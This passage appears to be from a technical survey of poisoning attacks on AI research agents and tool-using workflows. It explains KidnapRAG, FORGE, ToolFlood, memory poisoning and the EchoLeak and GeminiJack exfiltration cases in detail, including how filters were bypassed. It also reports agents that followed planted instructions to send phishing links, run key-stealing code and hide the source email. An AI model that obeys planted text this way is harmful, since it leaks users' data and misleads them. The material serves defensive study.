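Suppose the purchasing workflow runs five broad searches about valves, each with a 2% chance of returning the forged amendment, and one narrow search for delivery rules on pressurised equipment, with a 60% chance. The chance that at least one of the broad searches returns the amendment is about 10%, and including the narrow search raises it to about 64%. A developer who tested only the manager's original request could miss the narrow search, which accounts for most of the risk.

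## Changing the plan: later searches and subtasks

The calculation with six searches used a fixed list. In a working system, the planner chooses searches as it goes, depending on what it has already read, so one planted document can prompt a search that retrieves another.

### The feedback loop

Suppose the attacker's comparison article advises buyers of valves for pressurised equipment to check whether their company has a special delivery rule. The advice is sensible and contains no false claim. But a workflow that reads it may add a subtask to search for such a rule, and that search is the one most likely to return the forged amendment.

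Some invented numbers give an idea of the effect. Say the workflow retrieves the article (event *A*) in 40% of runs. When it has read the article, it runs the narrow search (event *N*) 75% of the time, compared with 5% of the time when it hasn't:

$$P(N)=P(A)\,P(N\mid A)+P(\lnot A)\,P(N\mid\lnot A)=0.4\times0.75+0.6\times0.05=0.33$$

If the narrow search returns the amendment 60% of the time, the workflow finds it this way in about 20% of all runs. Without the article, it would do so in 3%. A developer who tested each search separately would see no difference, because the article affects only which searches the workflow runs.

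The attacker can also influence the wording of the later search. If the search uses a term the attacker invented, it brings up almost no legitimate documents to compete with the planted one, whereas a search for valve certificates may bring up many.

### KidnapRAG: a trail of planted documents

In *KidnapRAG*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an invented name to lead systems step by step away from the questions they were given. Their attacker can publish documents that the system's search will index, and can see the intermediate searches that some products display to users. The attacker asks the target question, notes the searches, then prepares a trail of planted documents.

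A bait document targets one of the system's first searches. It begins with the text of that search, which makes it rank highly, and then redefines the task. In one example, the question was whether two plants are both orchids. The bait declared one of the plant names invalid and sent the system to look up a quotation by a person who doesn't exist.

Only planted documents mention the invented person, so the new search easily finds the chain-link documents. Each of these sustains the diversion by giving the system a reason to continue and another search to run. Finally, a malicious-instruction document tells the system to stop and output the attacker's answer. The attacker has to write new bait for each question but can reuse the other documents.

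KidnapRAG uses a trail of planted documents because agents often recover from a single one. When Choi and colleagues tried two earlier attacks on the orchid question, the model returned to the original question and searched for the second plant. With KidnapRAG, it followed the suggested search instead, and each further step filled more of its memory with planted text.

The researchers tested two agent frameworks with two models each. ReAct, which alternates reasoning with searches, ran Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. WebThinker, designed for models that reason at length, ran QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They took 100 questions from each of three sets that require facts from several documents: HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA. The attacker's answer was the same harmful phrase for every question. The table shows five of the 12 combinations of model and question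 set.

| Model and question set | Correct answers, before and during KidnapRAG | KidnapRAG success | PoisonedRAG success | Best of seven earlier attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MuSiQue | 38%, 1% | 78% | 4% | 21% |
| QwQ-32B, HotpotQA | 71%, 35% | 51% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MuSiQue | 32%, 8% | 66% | 10% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 60%, 9% | 54% | 2% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HotpotQA | 68%, 46% | 23% | 9% | 9% |

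PoisonedRAG is a weak baseline here because it relies on making a false answer believable, which is presumably hard when the answer is a harmful phrase unrelated to the question. On Qwen2.5, an older attack called Fake Completion, which presents the task as finished and then adds a new instruction, did almost as well as KidnapRAG. When Choi and colleagues resampled the questions, KidnapRAG's lead over the strongest competing attack was statistically significant in 9 of the 12 combinations.

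KidnapRAG's success rates are also for the best of five trail lengths for each combination. With Llama on MuSiQue, the attack succeeded 38% of the time with one chain-link step and 78% with two. With QwQ on HotpotQA, the rate rose from 19% with no chain-link steps to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four. An attacker who couldn't test several lengths on the target would probably do worse than the rates in the table.

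Removing parts of the trail helps show how the attack works. With QwQ on HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell from 51% to 9% without the bait. Combining the text of all the documents into a single document reduced it to 6%, so the content alone wasn't enough, and the system had to find it in stages. The chain links weren't always necessary, since with Qwen2.5 on 2WikiMultihopQA the attack succeeded 54% of the time with or without them.

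Without the final document, the attacker's phrase never appeared, but Qwen2.5's accuracy on HotpotQA still dropped from 68% to 24%. The diversion alone may be enough for an attacker who only wants a workflow to miss the right answer.

Hiding the intermediate searches from the attacker helped somewhat. QwQ's figure fell from 51% to 38% on HotpotQA and from 57% to 30% on MuSiQue. KidnapRAG also relies on instructions planted in documents, so defences against such instructions can weaken it. Marking retrieved text as data reduced the success rate with Llama on HotpotQA from 64% to 22%.

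All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The experiments leave out the much stronger models that companies now run as agents, which may be better at returning to the question. The 78% figure is therefore evidence that the method can work, not an estimate of today's risk.

### FORGE: planting a line of argument

KidnapRAG leaves odd queries in the search log, such as a search for a quotation from an unknown person during research on orchids. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack whose diverted searches stay close to the subject and whose documents contain arguments instead of orders. The attack targets deep research agents, which search over several rounds and write a long report with citations.

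The attacker starts with a false narrative. In the paper's main example, a user asks about the state of commercial nuclear fusion. The attacker wants the report to conclude that the mainstream magnetic approach has failed and that sonofusion, which would use sound waves, is taking over.

Each planted document contains its own chain of reasoning. It opens with a premise that few readers would dispute and proceeds through plausible steps to a claim, so that the claim looks like a conclusion and not a bare assertion. The documents also form a chain with one another. The first document's claim becomes a premise in the second, and so on until the fifth reaches the false narrative, $\mathcal{V}$:

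$$c_1\rightarrow c_2\rightarrow c_3\rightarrow c_4\rightarrow c_5=\mathcal{V}$$

Later documents cite the earlier ones as independent findings, which creates a false consensus as well as an argument.

The agent runs its first search before it divides up the request, so its plan depends on the results. If *q* is the request, $\mathcal{D}^{(0)}$ the documents from the first search and *L* the planning model, the list of subtasks is:

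$$\mathcal{T}=L(q,\mathcal{D}^{(0)})$$

The attacker can't change *q* or *L*, but can get documents into $\mathcal{D}^{(0)}$. If those documents present sonofusion as a serious contender, a careful planner has good reason to add a subtask about it. The search for that subtask then returns more planted documents, and the agent summarises them for the report. In a deeper investigation, the agent also starts another round of planning from this summary. In the fusion example, 77% of the subtasks followed the attacker's narrative, and 86% of the retrieved documents were planted.

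### Scoring the damage to a report

A yes-or-no success rate suits a short answer, but it doesn't measure how many planted claims a long report contains. Pan and colleagues therefore created PRISM (Poisoning Report Impact Severity Metric). A language model extracts 30 claims from the report, sorts them into five types, and judges whether each one matches a claim from the planted documents. Each type is weighted by how hard its claims are to verify and how much of a reader's view they may affect.

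| Type of claim | Weight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 4 | Cedar delivers in 12 days |
| Prescriptive | 5 | Buyers should insist on delivery within 14 days |
| Evaluative | 6 | Cedar is more dependable than Alder |
| Causal | 7 | Late valves cause most plant shutdowns |
| Framing | 8 | Choosing a valve supplier is mainly a question of speed |

PRISM is the planted claims' share of the total weight. If $C_R$ is the set of claims in the report, *w*(*c*) is a claim's weight, and *I*(*c*) is 1 for a claim that matches the planted documents and 0 for any other, then:

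$$\mathrm{PRISM}=\frac{\sum_{c\in C_R} I(c)\,w(c)}{\sum_{c\in C_R} w(c)}$$

For a report containing only the five claims in the table, the weights add up to 30. If the attacker planted the factual and prescriptive claims, PRISM would be 9/30, or 30%. If the attacker planted the causal and framing claims instead, PRISM would be 15/30, or 50%, even though two of the five claims are planted in both cases.

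The researchers chose the weights themselves and haven't calibrated them against how people read reports. Five other ways of weighting the claims produced the same trends, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Human annotators agreed with the model on 94.7% of 300 judgements about whether a claim was planted. They agreed less often about claim types, confirming 84.5% of 103 claims that the model had labelled causal.

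Pan and colleagues ran the attack on gpt-researcher, an open-source agent, using GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini, which are also old models. Across 25 questions with five planted documents each, PRISM averaged 26.4%. That figure is a share of the reports' weighted content, so it can't be compared directly with the success rates for KidnapRAG. The average was 35.1% for questions about future trends and 14.2% for comparisons of methods.

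Choosing a valve supplier is most like comparing methods. In reports that compared methods, 38.3% of the factual claims matched the planted documents, but only 3.3% of the framing claims did. An attacker may have less room to redefine the question when the things to compare are fixed.

The researchers tested the parts of the attack separately on ten of the questions. Five varied documents without chains of reasoning scored 20.6%. Adding reasoning inside each document raised this to 27.9%, and connecting the documents raised it to 38.5%. PoisonedRAG scored 23.0% on the same questions.

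The full attack scored well above its 25-question average on this subset, so these ten questions were unusually favourable to it. Its score also depended heavily on the agent. It scored 15.9% on DeerFlow and 7.5% on Perplexica, two other open-source agents. Perplexica filters its search results more aggressively, and for some questions few or no planted documents got through.

### The transplant experiment

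Extra planted documents could damage a report by supplying more false evidence for each subtask or by changing the subtasks. In an ordinary run both happen together, so we can't tell from a higher score which one mattered.

Pan and colleagues separated the two by moving plans from one run to another. They saved the subtask lists from runs with one planted document and from runs with five. Then they repeated the research with each list held fixed, adding either one or five planted documents to the searches. They did this for all 25 questions and obtained these average PRISM scores:

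| Plan | One planted document in the searches | Five planted documents in the searches |
|---|---|---|
| From the run with one planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| From the run with five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

With the weakly poisoned plan, planting five documents instead of one made no difference. Pan and colleagues attribute this to the subtasks, which rarely led to searches for the attacker's subject and so gave the extra documents little chance to contribute.

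Switching to the heavily poisoned plan added 8.7 percentage points, even with only one planted document in the searches. With that plan, the four extra documents added another 6.7 points. The plan therefore had its own effect and also determined whether more false evidence had any effect.

Because the experiment doesn't include a clean plan, the table can't separate the effect of the subtasks from that of the evidence, and both may have contributed to the first 14.1%. Some of the differences may also be chance. The heavily poisoned plan with five documents scored 29.5%, while the ordinary attack, which is nearly the same setup, scored 26.4% on the same questions. If scores can vary by about three points between runs, the exact tie at 14.1% may be partly luck, but an effect of 8.7 points is harder to attribute to chance.

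The result means that removing planted documents from later searches may come too late, because the agent will keep pursuing the attacker's subtasks. Pan and colleagues therefore designed their defence, Root Query Anchoring, to act on the plan.

### How framing turns into apparent fact

In Pan and colleagues' tests with three planted documents, PRISM stayed between 13% and 16% at every depth of investigation. They had expected deeper investigations to give planted documents more opportunities to spread, because the agent goes through more rounds of planning and searching. The form of the planted material did change with depth. Shallow reports tended to present the attacker's narrative openly, as a way of seeing the whole subject, while deeper reports stated more of it as fact.

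One question concerned the next generation of solar cells. At a depth of two, the report claimed there was a general shift from perovskite, a material used in new kinds of solar cell, to protein films. At a depth of four, it included fabricated test results in which perovskite panels lost more than 40% of their efficiency within eight months, while the protein films reached an efficiency of 32.5%.

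Each round of research works from a summary of the previous one. According to Pan and colleagues, the summaries keep the planted premises but dilute the language that would have revealed the sources' slant. A reader might question a sweeping announcement about the future of solar power but accept a precise figure with a citation. The figure is easier to check, but that helps only if the reader or another program looks for the original tests.

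PRISM may understate this change. It gives a factual claim half the weight of a framing claim, so the score can stay level while the number of planted claims rises.

### Changing the criterion without redirecting the search

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that an attacker doesn't always have to capture the plan, although the transplant experiment might suggest otherwise. In their attack, called agenda seeding, the attacker invents a standard for judging products and publishes test results in which the attacker's product does best. The invented standard resembles the false 14-day rule in the valve example, but it comes from a buying guide instead of a supposed company policy.

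The researchers made up five products in each of 20 real categories, such as portable power stations, and wrote pages about them. In each category, one product was clearly the best, and the attacker wanted the third-best to win. The attacker planted three pages. The first was a buying guide that didn't mention the attacker's product. It agreed with the honest reviews but added that most reviewers overlook a certain measure. The other two explained the measure and reported that the attacker's product led on it by a wide margin. None of the three pages contained an instruction to an AI system.

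The table shows the share of runs in which the agent ranked the attacker's product first. Each figure covers 100 runs, divided among Qwen3.8-Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3. These models are much newer than those in the KidnapRAG and FORGE experiments.

| What the attacker planted | 18 honest pages in the category | 6 honest pages in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| Three pages calling the product the best | 0% | 6% |
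| The same pages with an instruction to the AI | 5% | 1% |
| The buying guide and two pages about the measure | 16% | 28% |

Agents read the pages praising the product in every run but sided with the honest majority. No honest page mentioned the invented measure, so none contradicted it. The product never won without an attack, so the 16% and 28% are also increases over the clean result.

The agents searched for the invented measure in 72% of runs with 18 honest pages and in 88% with six. This is the feedback loop, but agents also found the attacker's pages without it. With six honest pages, the first round of general searches had already found the attacker's pages about the measure in 82% of runs. When Luo and colleagues limited two of the models to a single round of searching among 18 honest pages, the attack succeeded in about 6% of runs instead of 12.5%. The difference was five runs in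 80, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

These results are compatible with the transplant experiment. Changing the plan matters most when the planted evidence is about something the agent wouldn't otherwise look up. An ordinary search about power stations can find a page about a new measure for them. Similarly, a workflow that looks up the company's valve-buying rules could find the forged delivery rule without a change to its plan.

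The models differed mainly in how much weight they gave the measure. DeepSeek mentioned it in every report but ranked the attacker's product first or second in only 7.5% of runs, compared with almost half for Qwen. An agent can therefore follow a planted lead and report what it found but give it little weight, and counting diverted searches would not show this.

### Following links instead of searching

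A planted page can also link directly to others. In *EcoGEO*, Ye, Mao and colleagues (2026) invented products and created an entry page for each, written like a buying guide, that linked to six supporting pages in the style of reviews, news reports and forum threads. They tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.6-27B on requests for product recommendations.

In one set of 64 requests, GPT-5.1 recommended the invented product 67% of the time with linked pages, and 39% with six separately optimised pages that didn't link to each other. The linked pages also raised the rate for the other two models, by about 8 percentage points for Claude and 14 for Qwen. The product counted as recommended even if it wasn't the agent's first choice.

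The effect on later searches was less consistent. GPT-5.1 searched for the product by name in 36% of runs with the linked pages and 6% of runs with the separate ones, while Claude did so in 20% and 34% respectively.

An agent can reach planted evidence by following links instead of searching. In a further test on 121 shopping requests, GPT-5.1 had to open the entry page first. Adding links to that page raised recommendations from 70% to 93%, while searches for the product fell from 46% to 41%. A developer who monitors only the agent's queries would therefore miss some of the ways it collected planted evidence.

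The test conditions considerably favoured the attacker. The first search always returned the planted entry page as the fifth result, and a search for the product's name returned only planted pages. The second condition is realistic, since an invented name has no competing pages, but on the real web the attacker would first have to get the entry page into the agent's search results.

### Getting into the first search on the real web

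The same difficulty affects the other experiments. Pan and colleagues mixed planted documents with real search results and ranked them by similarity to the query. Their simulation left out site reputation, page age and spam filters, so they describe the scores as an upper bound. With five planted documents, 52% of what the agent retrieved was planted, a share few attackers could expect on a well-covered subject. Luo and colleagues used a small invented web in which each search returned four pages.

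An attacker can avoid some of this competition by adding text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) that, for many common topics, research agents repeatedly draw on the same user-written pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. According to Luo and colleagues' summary of the main result, after an edit of about 13 words to one such page, three open-source agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of reports.

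In a more aggressive version, the attacker poisoned an entire Reddit forum. Reports then cited the planted material 30% to 53% of the time, even though it made up only 0.5% to 4% of the retrieved content. That share is much closer to what an attacker could achieve on the open web than the 52% in the FORGE experiments. But a citation doesn't show that the planted text changed the agent's plan or its conclusion.

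For OpenAI's and Google's research products, Zhang and colleagues analysed only which pages the products retrieved and cited. Luo and colleagues reviewed 34 studies of attacks and defences for search agents and related systems, nine of which dealt with planning. None tested a poisoning attack on a commercial research product from the planted page to the finished report. Such a test could expose real users to false information, so Luo and colleagues suggest that researchers work with the companies on controlled copies of their systems.

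## Changing actions: tool calls, hand-offs between agents and reported cases

A false conclusion in a research report has little effect until someone acts on it, but a workflow that can send emails, run programs or prepare payments may act on it before anyone has read the report.

### How a sentence becomes a payment

A language model can't make a payment itself. It writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments, such as a payee and an amount, and ordinary software carries out the request. Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, express this step as a formula, which in simplified notation is:

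$$(\tau,\alpha)\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid q,C)$$

Here *q* is the current instruction, *C* is the list of available tools, and π is again the model's way of choosing. The result is either a tool τ from that list, with its arguments α, or no tool. When the purchasing workflow reaches this step, the model has also read the retrieved documents, so text planted in them can affect every part of the request.

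| Part of the request | Where it should come from | How planted text could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool for finding bank details | The company's supplier register | A web page claims that suppliers now publish their details online |
| Payee | The choice made under the purchasing policy | The forged 14-day rule leaves only Cedar |
| Account number | The supplier register | An email gives false "new" bank details |
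| Amount | The supplier's quotation | An article gives a false price |

The payment software can check that an account number has the right format and that the workflow has permission to pay. A number copied from a false email passes both checks, because the request does not record which document the number came from.

If the workflow hands the job to a payments agent, that agent can confirm that 5,000 valves at $46 each cost $230,000, but it can't tell where the account number came from because the email isn't in its context.

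### One poisoned email in an office assistant

Chang and colleagues tested what an assistant would do after finding a single malicious email. They took one user's mailbox from a public archive of Enron emails and had a Claude model write ten questions that this user might ask. For each question, they planted one email, using their retrieval method to make it easy to find.

In the single-agent tests, one agent could search the mailbox, send email, look up contacts and run programs. In the multi-agent test, an orchestrator divided the job among several agents, including one that searched the mailbox, one that wrote code and one that ran it. The researchers repeated each test five times, so each figure in the table is based on about 50 runs. The planted email in these runs contained an optimised fragment and the user's question.

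| Setting | What the attacker wanted | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| One agent | Send an email with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| One agent | Copy the attack into outgoing email, so that it spreads | 18% | 64% |
| One agent | Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| One agent | Run a program that sends out private keys | 2% | 22% |
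| Several agents | Run a program that sends out private keys | 80% | 36% |

The keys in the last two rows give access to other computers. The 80% figure is the paper's headline result, which its abstract reports as "over 80%".

GPT-4o rarely gave the attacker's fixed answer but almost always emailed the contacts. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model tended to avoid producing openly harmful text, such as a malicious program, but more readily completed what looked like routine email work. If so, an attacker is most likely to succeed by requesting something the assistant often does anyway.

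The researchers also tested plain RAG, where the model could only answer questions. They planted one document telling the model to answer "Yes" to everything, and excluded questions it already answered that way. Success rates ranged from 10% to 100% across the open models and test corpora. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable, and larger models were no safer.

In the multi-agent test, GPT-4o ran the program in 58% of trials when Chang and colleagues placed the attack text directly in its context, and in 80% when the system had to find the email by searching. The higher rate is surprising because a search can only add a chance of failure. However, the email in the search test also repeated the user's question, which may have made its instructions look more relevant to the task. Text added to improve an email's ranking can therefore also change what the model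 does after reading it. The effect isn't consistent, since with GPT-4o mini the rate fell from 54% to 36%.

### What the second agent doesn't see

GPT-4o ran the malicious program in 2% of single-agent trials and 80% of multi-agent trials. Chang and colleagues think this may be because each agent sees only part of the job. An agent that has read both the question and the email can notice that summarising emails doesn't require a program. The agent that runs the code sees neither, and receives the program from what appears to be a trusted agent.

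The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The multi-agent test also used a different agent framework and attack text rewritten to follow a template designed for such systems, so some of the 78-point difference may come from those changes. GPT-4o mini's rate rose much less, from 22% to 36%. A cleaner test would keep the planted email the same and change only whether the agent running the code could see it.

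GPT-4o is also an old model, released in May 2024. The 80% figure shows that an attack can succeed through a hand-off between agents even if the model looks cautious when it works alone, but it is a poor estimate of how often the attack would succeed today.

### How well newer models resist planted instructions

Developers now publish their own measurements, often in system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. The table gives figures for models released in 2026. Those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and the browser and Gray Swan figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The GPT-6 Sol data come from Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), and the last two rows come from ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

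| Model | Test of indirect prompt injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, one attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
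| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's reported result | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Attacks through documents, emails and web pages | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Compared with GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% |

Claude Opus 5 has three different rates in this table, from 0% to 4.8%, so a single number can't describe how safe a model is. Comparing companies is even harder. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that their disclosures differ too much for quick comparisons to be reliable.

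An attacker who can keep trying succeeds far more often than the rate for one attempt suggests. On the graphical interface, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, while 200 attempts produced at least one success in 78.6% of test cases. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in just 25 would be 1 − 0.822²⁵, or about 99%. Assuming independence can therefore exaggerate the risk from repetition.

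Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on all its prompt injection evaluations. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Long office tasks may be harder to protect than the developers' tests suggest. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, built a benchmark of such tasks, including one in which an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacks try to steal data, install ransomware or change systems without permission. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. The company believes no other benchmark includes a successful attack on that model.

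The percentages in the table all concern planted instructions, so they don't measure resistance to false facts, such as a fake notice of new bank details. They also don't show what happens after a hand-off, because a model may reliably reject a malicious program in an email and still run the same program when another agent supplies it.

### Crowding the right tool out of the list

Resisting injected instructions also doesn't help a model that is never offered the right tool. A system with thousands of tools can't fit all their descriptions in the model's context, so it often searches the tools' names and descriptions as it would search documents, and offers the model only the top *k*. An attacker can then poison the descriptions as they would any other corpus.

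Earlier attacks on tool choice mostly tried to make a malicious tool look better than the honest ones beside it. Jawad and Brunel's attack, ToolFlood, removes the honest ones. The attacker publishes many tools whose descriptions closely match a certain kind of request, until they fill every place in the list. With $\mathcal{T}$ for the whole catalogue and $\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ for the attacker's tools, the list is completely captured when:

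$$R_k(q;\mathcal{T})\subseteq\mathcal{T}_{\mathrm{adv}}$$

The model can then choose one of the attacker's tools or none. For example, if the purchasing workflow needs a tool to look up bank details, the model might be shown only the five highest-ranked tools, all the attacker's, while the tool for the company's supplier register ranks sixth. The model would then pick one of the attacker's tools even though its choice was sensible given the list.

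The attacker has a language model write a large pool of tool descriptions, each meant to suit several sample requests. A program then picks the descriptions that match the most requests among those that still have too few malicious matches. The attacker needs examples of what users ask, but no access to the target's retriever or its list of legitimate tools.

Jawad and Brunel tested ToolFlood on ToolBench, a catalogue of 11,759 tools. They wrote 150 requests for each of ten kinds of task, using 100 to build the attack and 50 to test it. The attack used an average of 145 malicious tools per task, about 1.2% of the catalogue's size. These tools filled the whole list of retrieved tools for 91% of the test requests, and the model chose one of them 95% to 96% of the time.

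GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini chose malicious tools at nearly the same rate. These are older models, but a newer one would have to choose from the same list of tools. Its main advantage would be that it could choose none of them, if it could tell that none was trustworthy.

The attack also works when malicious tools fill only part of the list. In a test with GPT-4o mini, five malicious tools filled the whole list for only 31% of requests, yet the model chose one of them for 64%. With 25 malicious tools, they filled the list for 81% of requests and the model chose one for 93%.

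The researchers adapted PoisonedRAG to write tool descriptions, and it did nearly as well on ToolBench when given 100 tools per task. The model chose one of the attack's tools for 91% to 92% of requests. Flooding a catalogue with unrelated tools had success rates of 1% or less, so the attack depends on both the number of tools and their match to the requests.

Six defences gave these results with GPT-4o and 100 malicious tools:

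| Defence | Model chose a malicious tool | Malicious tools filled the list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Filter for planted instructions | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Keyword search combined with embeddings | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removal of near-duplicate tools | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Reranking for variety | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Ranking partly by reputation | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0% |

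The instruction filter had no effect because the descriptions contain no instructions. Reputation scores helped only moderately, even though the test gave every malicious tool a much lower score than every honest one. Limiting the number of tools per publisher worked best, but the test assumed that all the malicious tools came from one account. With five places on the list and a limit of two tools per publisher, an attacker with three accounts could fill the list again.

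The experiment applies mainly to open catalogues, where anyone with a free account or a cheap domain name can publish tools. Jawad and Brunel's examples are OpenAI's GPT Store and the official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. In a company catalogue with careful vetting, the attacker would first have to compromise a trusted publisher. The test requests also came from the same ten tasks the attacker had prepared for, so the results don't show how well the attack would work on unexpected requests. An attacker can also influence the choice of tool through a workflow's stored memory, without publishing any tools.

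### EchoLeak and GeminiJack

Security researchers have also made widely used commercial assistants leak data through retrieved text. Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a worker's email and files. The attacker sent an email about an ordinary subject, such as how a company trains new staff. According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack began when the recipient asked Copilot about that subject. Copilot then found the email and followed the instructions in it.

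Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link, although they must still ask a question that retrieves the email.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attack on Microsoft's Copilot got past several defences. Microsoft had a classifier to detect planted instructions, but the email containing them read like a request to its human recipient, and the classifier let it through. The instructions made Copilot add an image to its answer and put sensitive information in the image's web address. A filter should have removed the address, but the attacker used a link format that it missed. Microsoft's software also blocked images from unknown sites, so the attacker routed the image request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. When the user's program automatically tried to load the image, the request sent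 the information out.

Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so requiring approval for outgoing messages would not have stopped the leak. Displaying an answer caused the leak, so developers who list the actions a workflow can take need to include anything other software does automatically with the workflow's output.

GeminiJack used a similar route to get data out of Google's Gemini Enterprise, an assistant that searches a company's Gmail, calendars and documents. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* quotes an example from Noma Security, which discovered GeminiJack. An attacker shares a document about budgets with someone at the company, and when any employee later searches for budgets, Gemini retrieves it. The document contains hidden instructions for Gemini to search the company's other material for terms such as "confidential" or "salary"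 and put the results in an image address. The employee still gets the budget information.

Both attacks add a subgoal to the workflow without changing the answer to the employee's question. In EchoLeak, the email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email, and the victim saw at most what looked like a broken image.

| | EchoLeak | GeminiJack |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search |
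| Discoverer | Aim Security | Noma Security |
| Planted item | Email | Shared document, calendar invitation or email |
| Report to the company | January 2025 | June 2025 |
| Fix | May 2025 | By November 2025 |
| Publication | 11 June 2025 | 8 December 2025 |

SecurityWeek gives May instead of June for Noma's report to Google. Microsoft released its first fix in April 2025, but The Decoder reports that new problems appeared in May. Microsoft made the final fix on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images, and links in the format the attacker used, from incoming external content.

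Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Google changed how Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search work with their search indexes and fully separated the two products. But Google hadn't published the technical details when Noma announced the flaw, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the fix would stop other planted instructions or only this way of extracting data.

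### Demonstrations and attacks on real victims

EchoLeak and GeminiJack worked on real products, but the published accounts describe researchers' demonstrations, not thefts. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from a production AI system, but report no evidence that criminals used it. Microsoft rated the flaw's potential severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5. Noma's video of GeminiJack showed data leaving a Gemini Enterprise environment, and Google confirmed Noma's description of the flaw to SecurityWeek.

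A third demonstration, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research when a user connected it to Gmail. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an email with invisible instructions to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing the data. The researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The demonstration wasn't evidence of an attack on real victims either.

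ShadowLeak also shows why a lack of known victims is only limited reassurance. The request carrying the data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the user's browser or in their employer's monitoring of its own computers. The employer would largely depend on the AI provider to discover the theft.

There is some indirect evidence of real losses. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach caused by prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. This average implies that IBM counted actual breaches, but it doesn't show how many began with a retrieved document. PromptArmor bases its benchmark on "real-world attack chains" found by its own researchers, a description that could cover both criminal attacks and demonstrations like EchoLeak.

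## Poison stored in memory, and how it is traced and removed

The assistants in EchoLeak and GeminiJack leaked data only while the planted text was in their context. If a workflow saves planted text in its notes, the text can keep affecting the workflow after someone deletes the original document.

### From a document to the workflow's own note

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning, describes the route in two formulas. At the end of session *t*, the system updates its long-term memory from the session's record, τ, which includes everything the agent read:

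$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

*M* here is the store that outlasts a session, not the working memory of a single run. *U* covers whatever the memory software does when it writes, such as extracting facts or merging entries. Before each session, the system searches the store for entries *c* that suit the new request *x*:

$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

Planted text that gets through *U* once can therefore come back through ρ in any later session. Suppose the workflow reads the forged 14-day amendment while it is buying valves. It might save three kinds of note:

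| Kind of note | What the workflow saves | Effect on a later purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Cedar won because only Cedar met the delivery limit | Cedar looks like a proven supplier |
| Preference | Purchasing wants delivery within 14 days for pressurised equipment | The false rule applies to pumps and gauges too |
| Past example | The steps of the completed order | The workflow copies the same choices |

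When someone orders pressure gauges three months later, the system may retrieve the preference without the amendment. The note doesn't include the original file's name, its date or the clerk who saved it unless the memory software recorded them. Its wording may also be new, so a search for sentences from the amendment may miss it. The note appears in the context as the company's own preference instead of as a retrieved document. An integrity label, which shows whether data came only from trusted sources, could preserve the distinction, but only if the software copied it to the note.

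### Attackers who can write to the store

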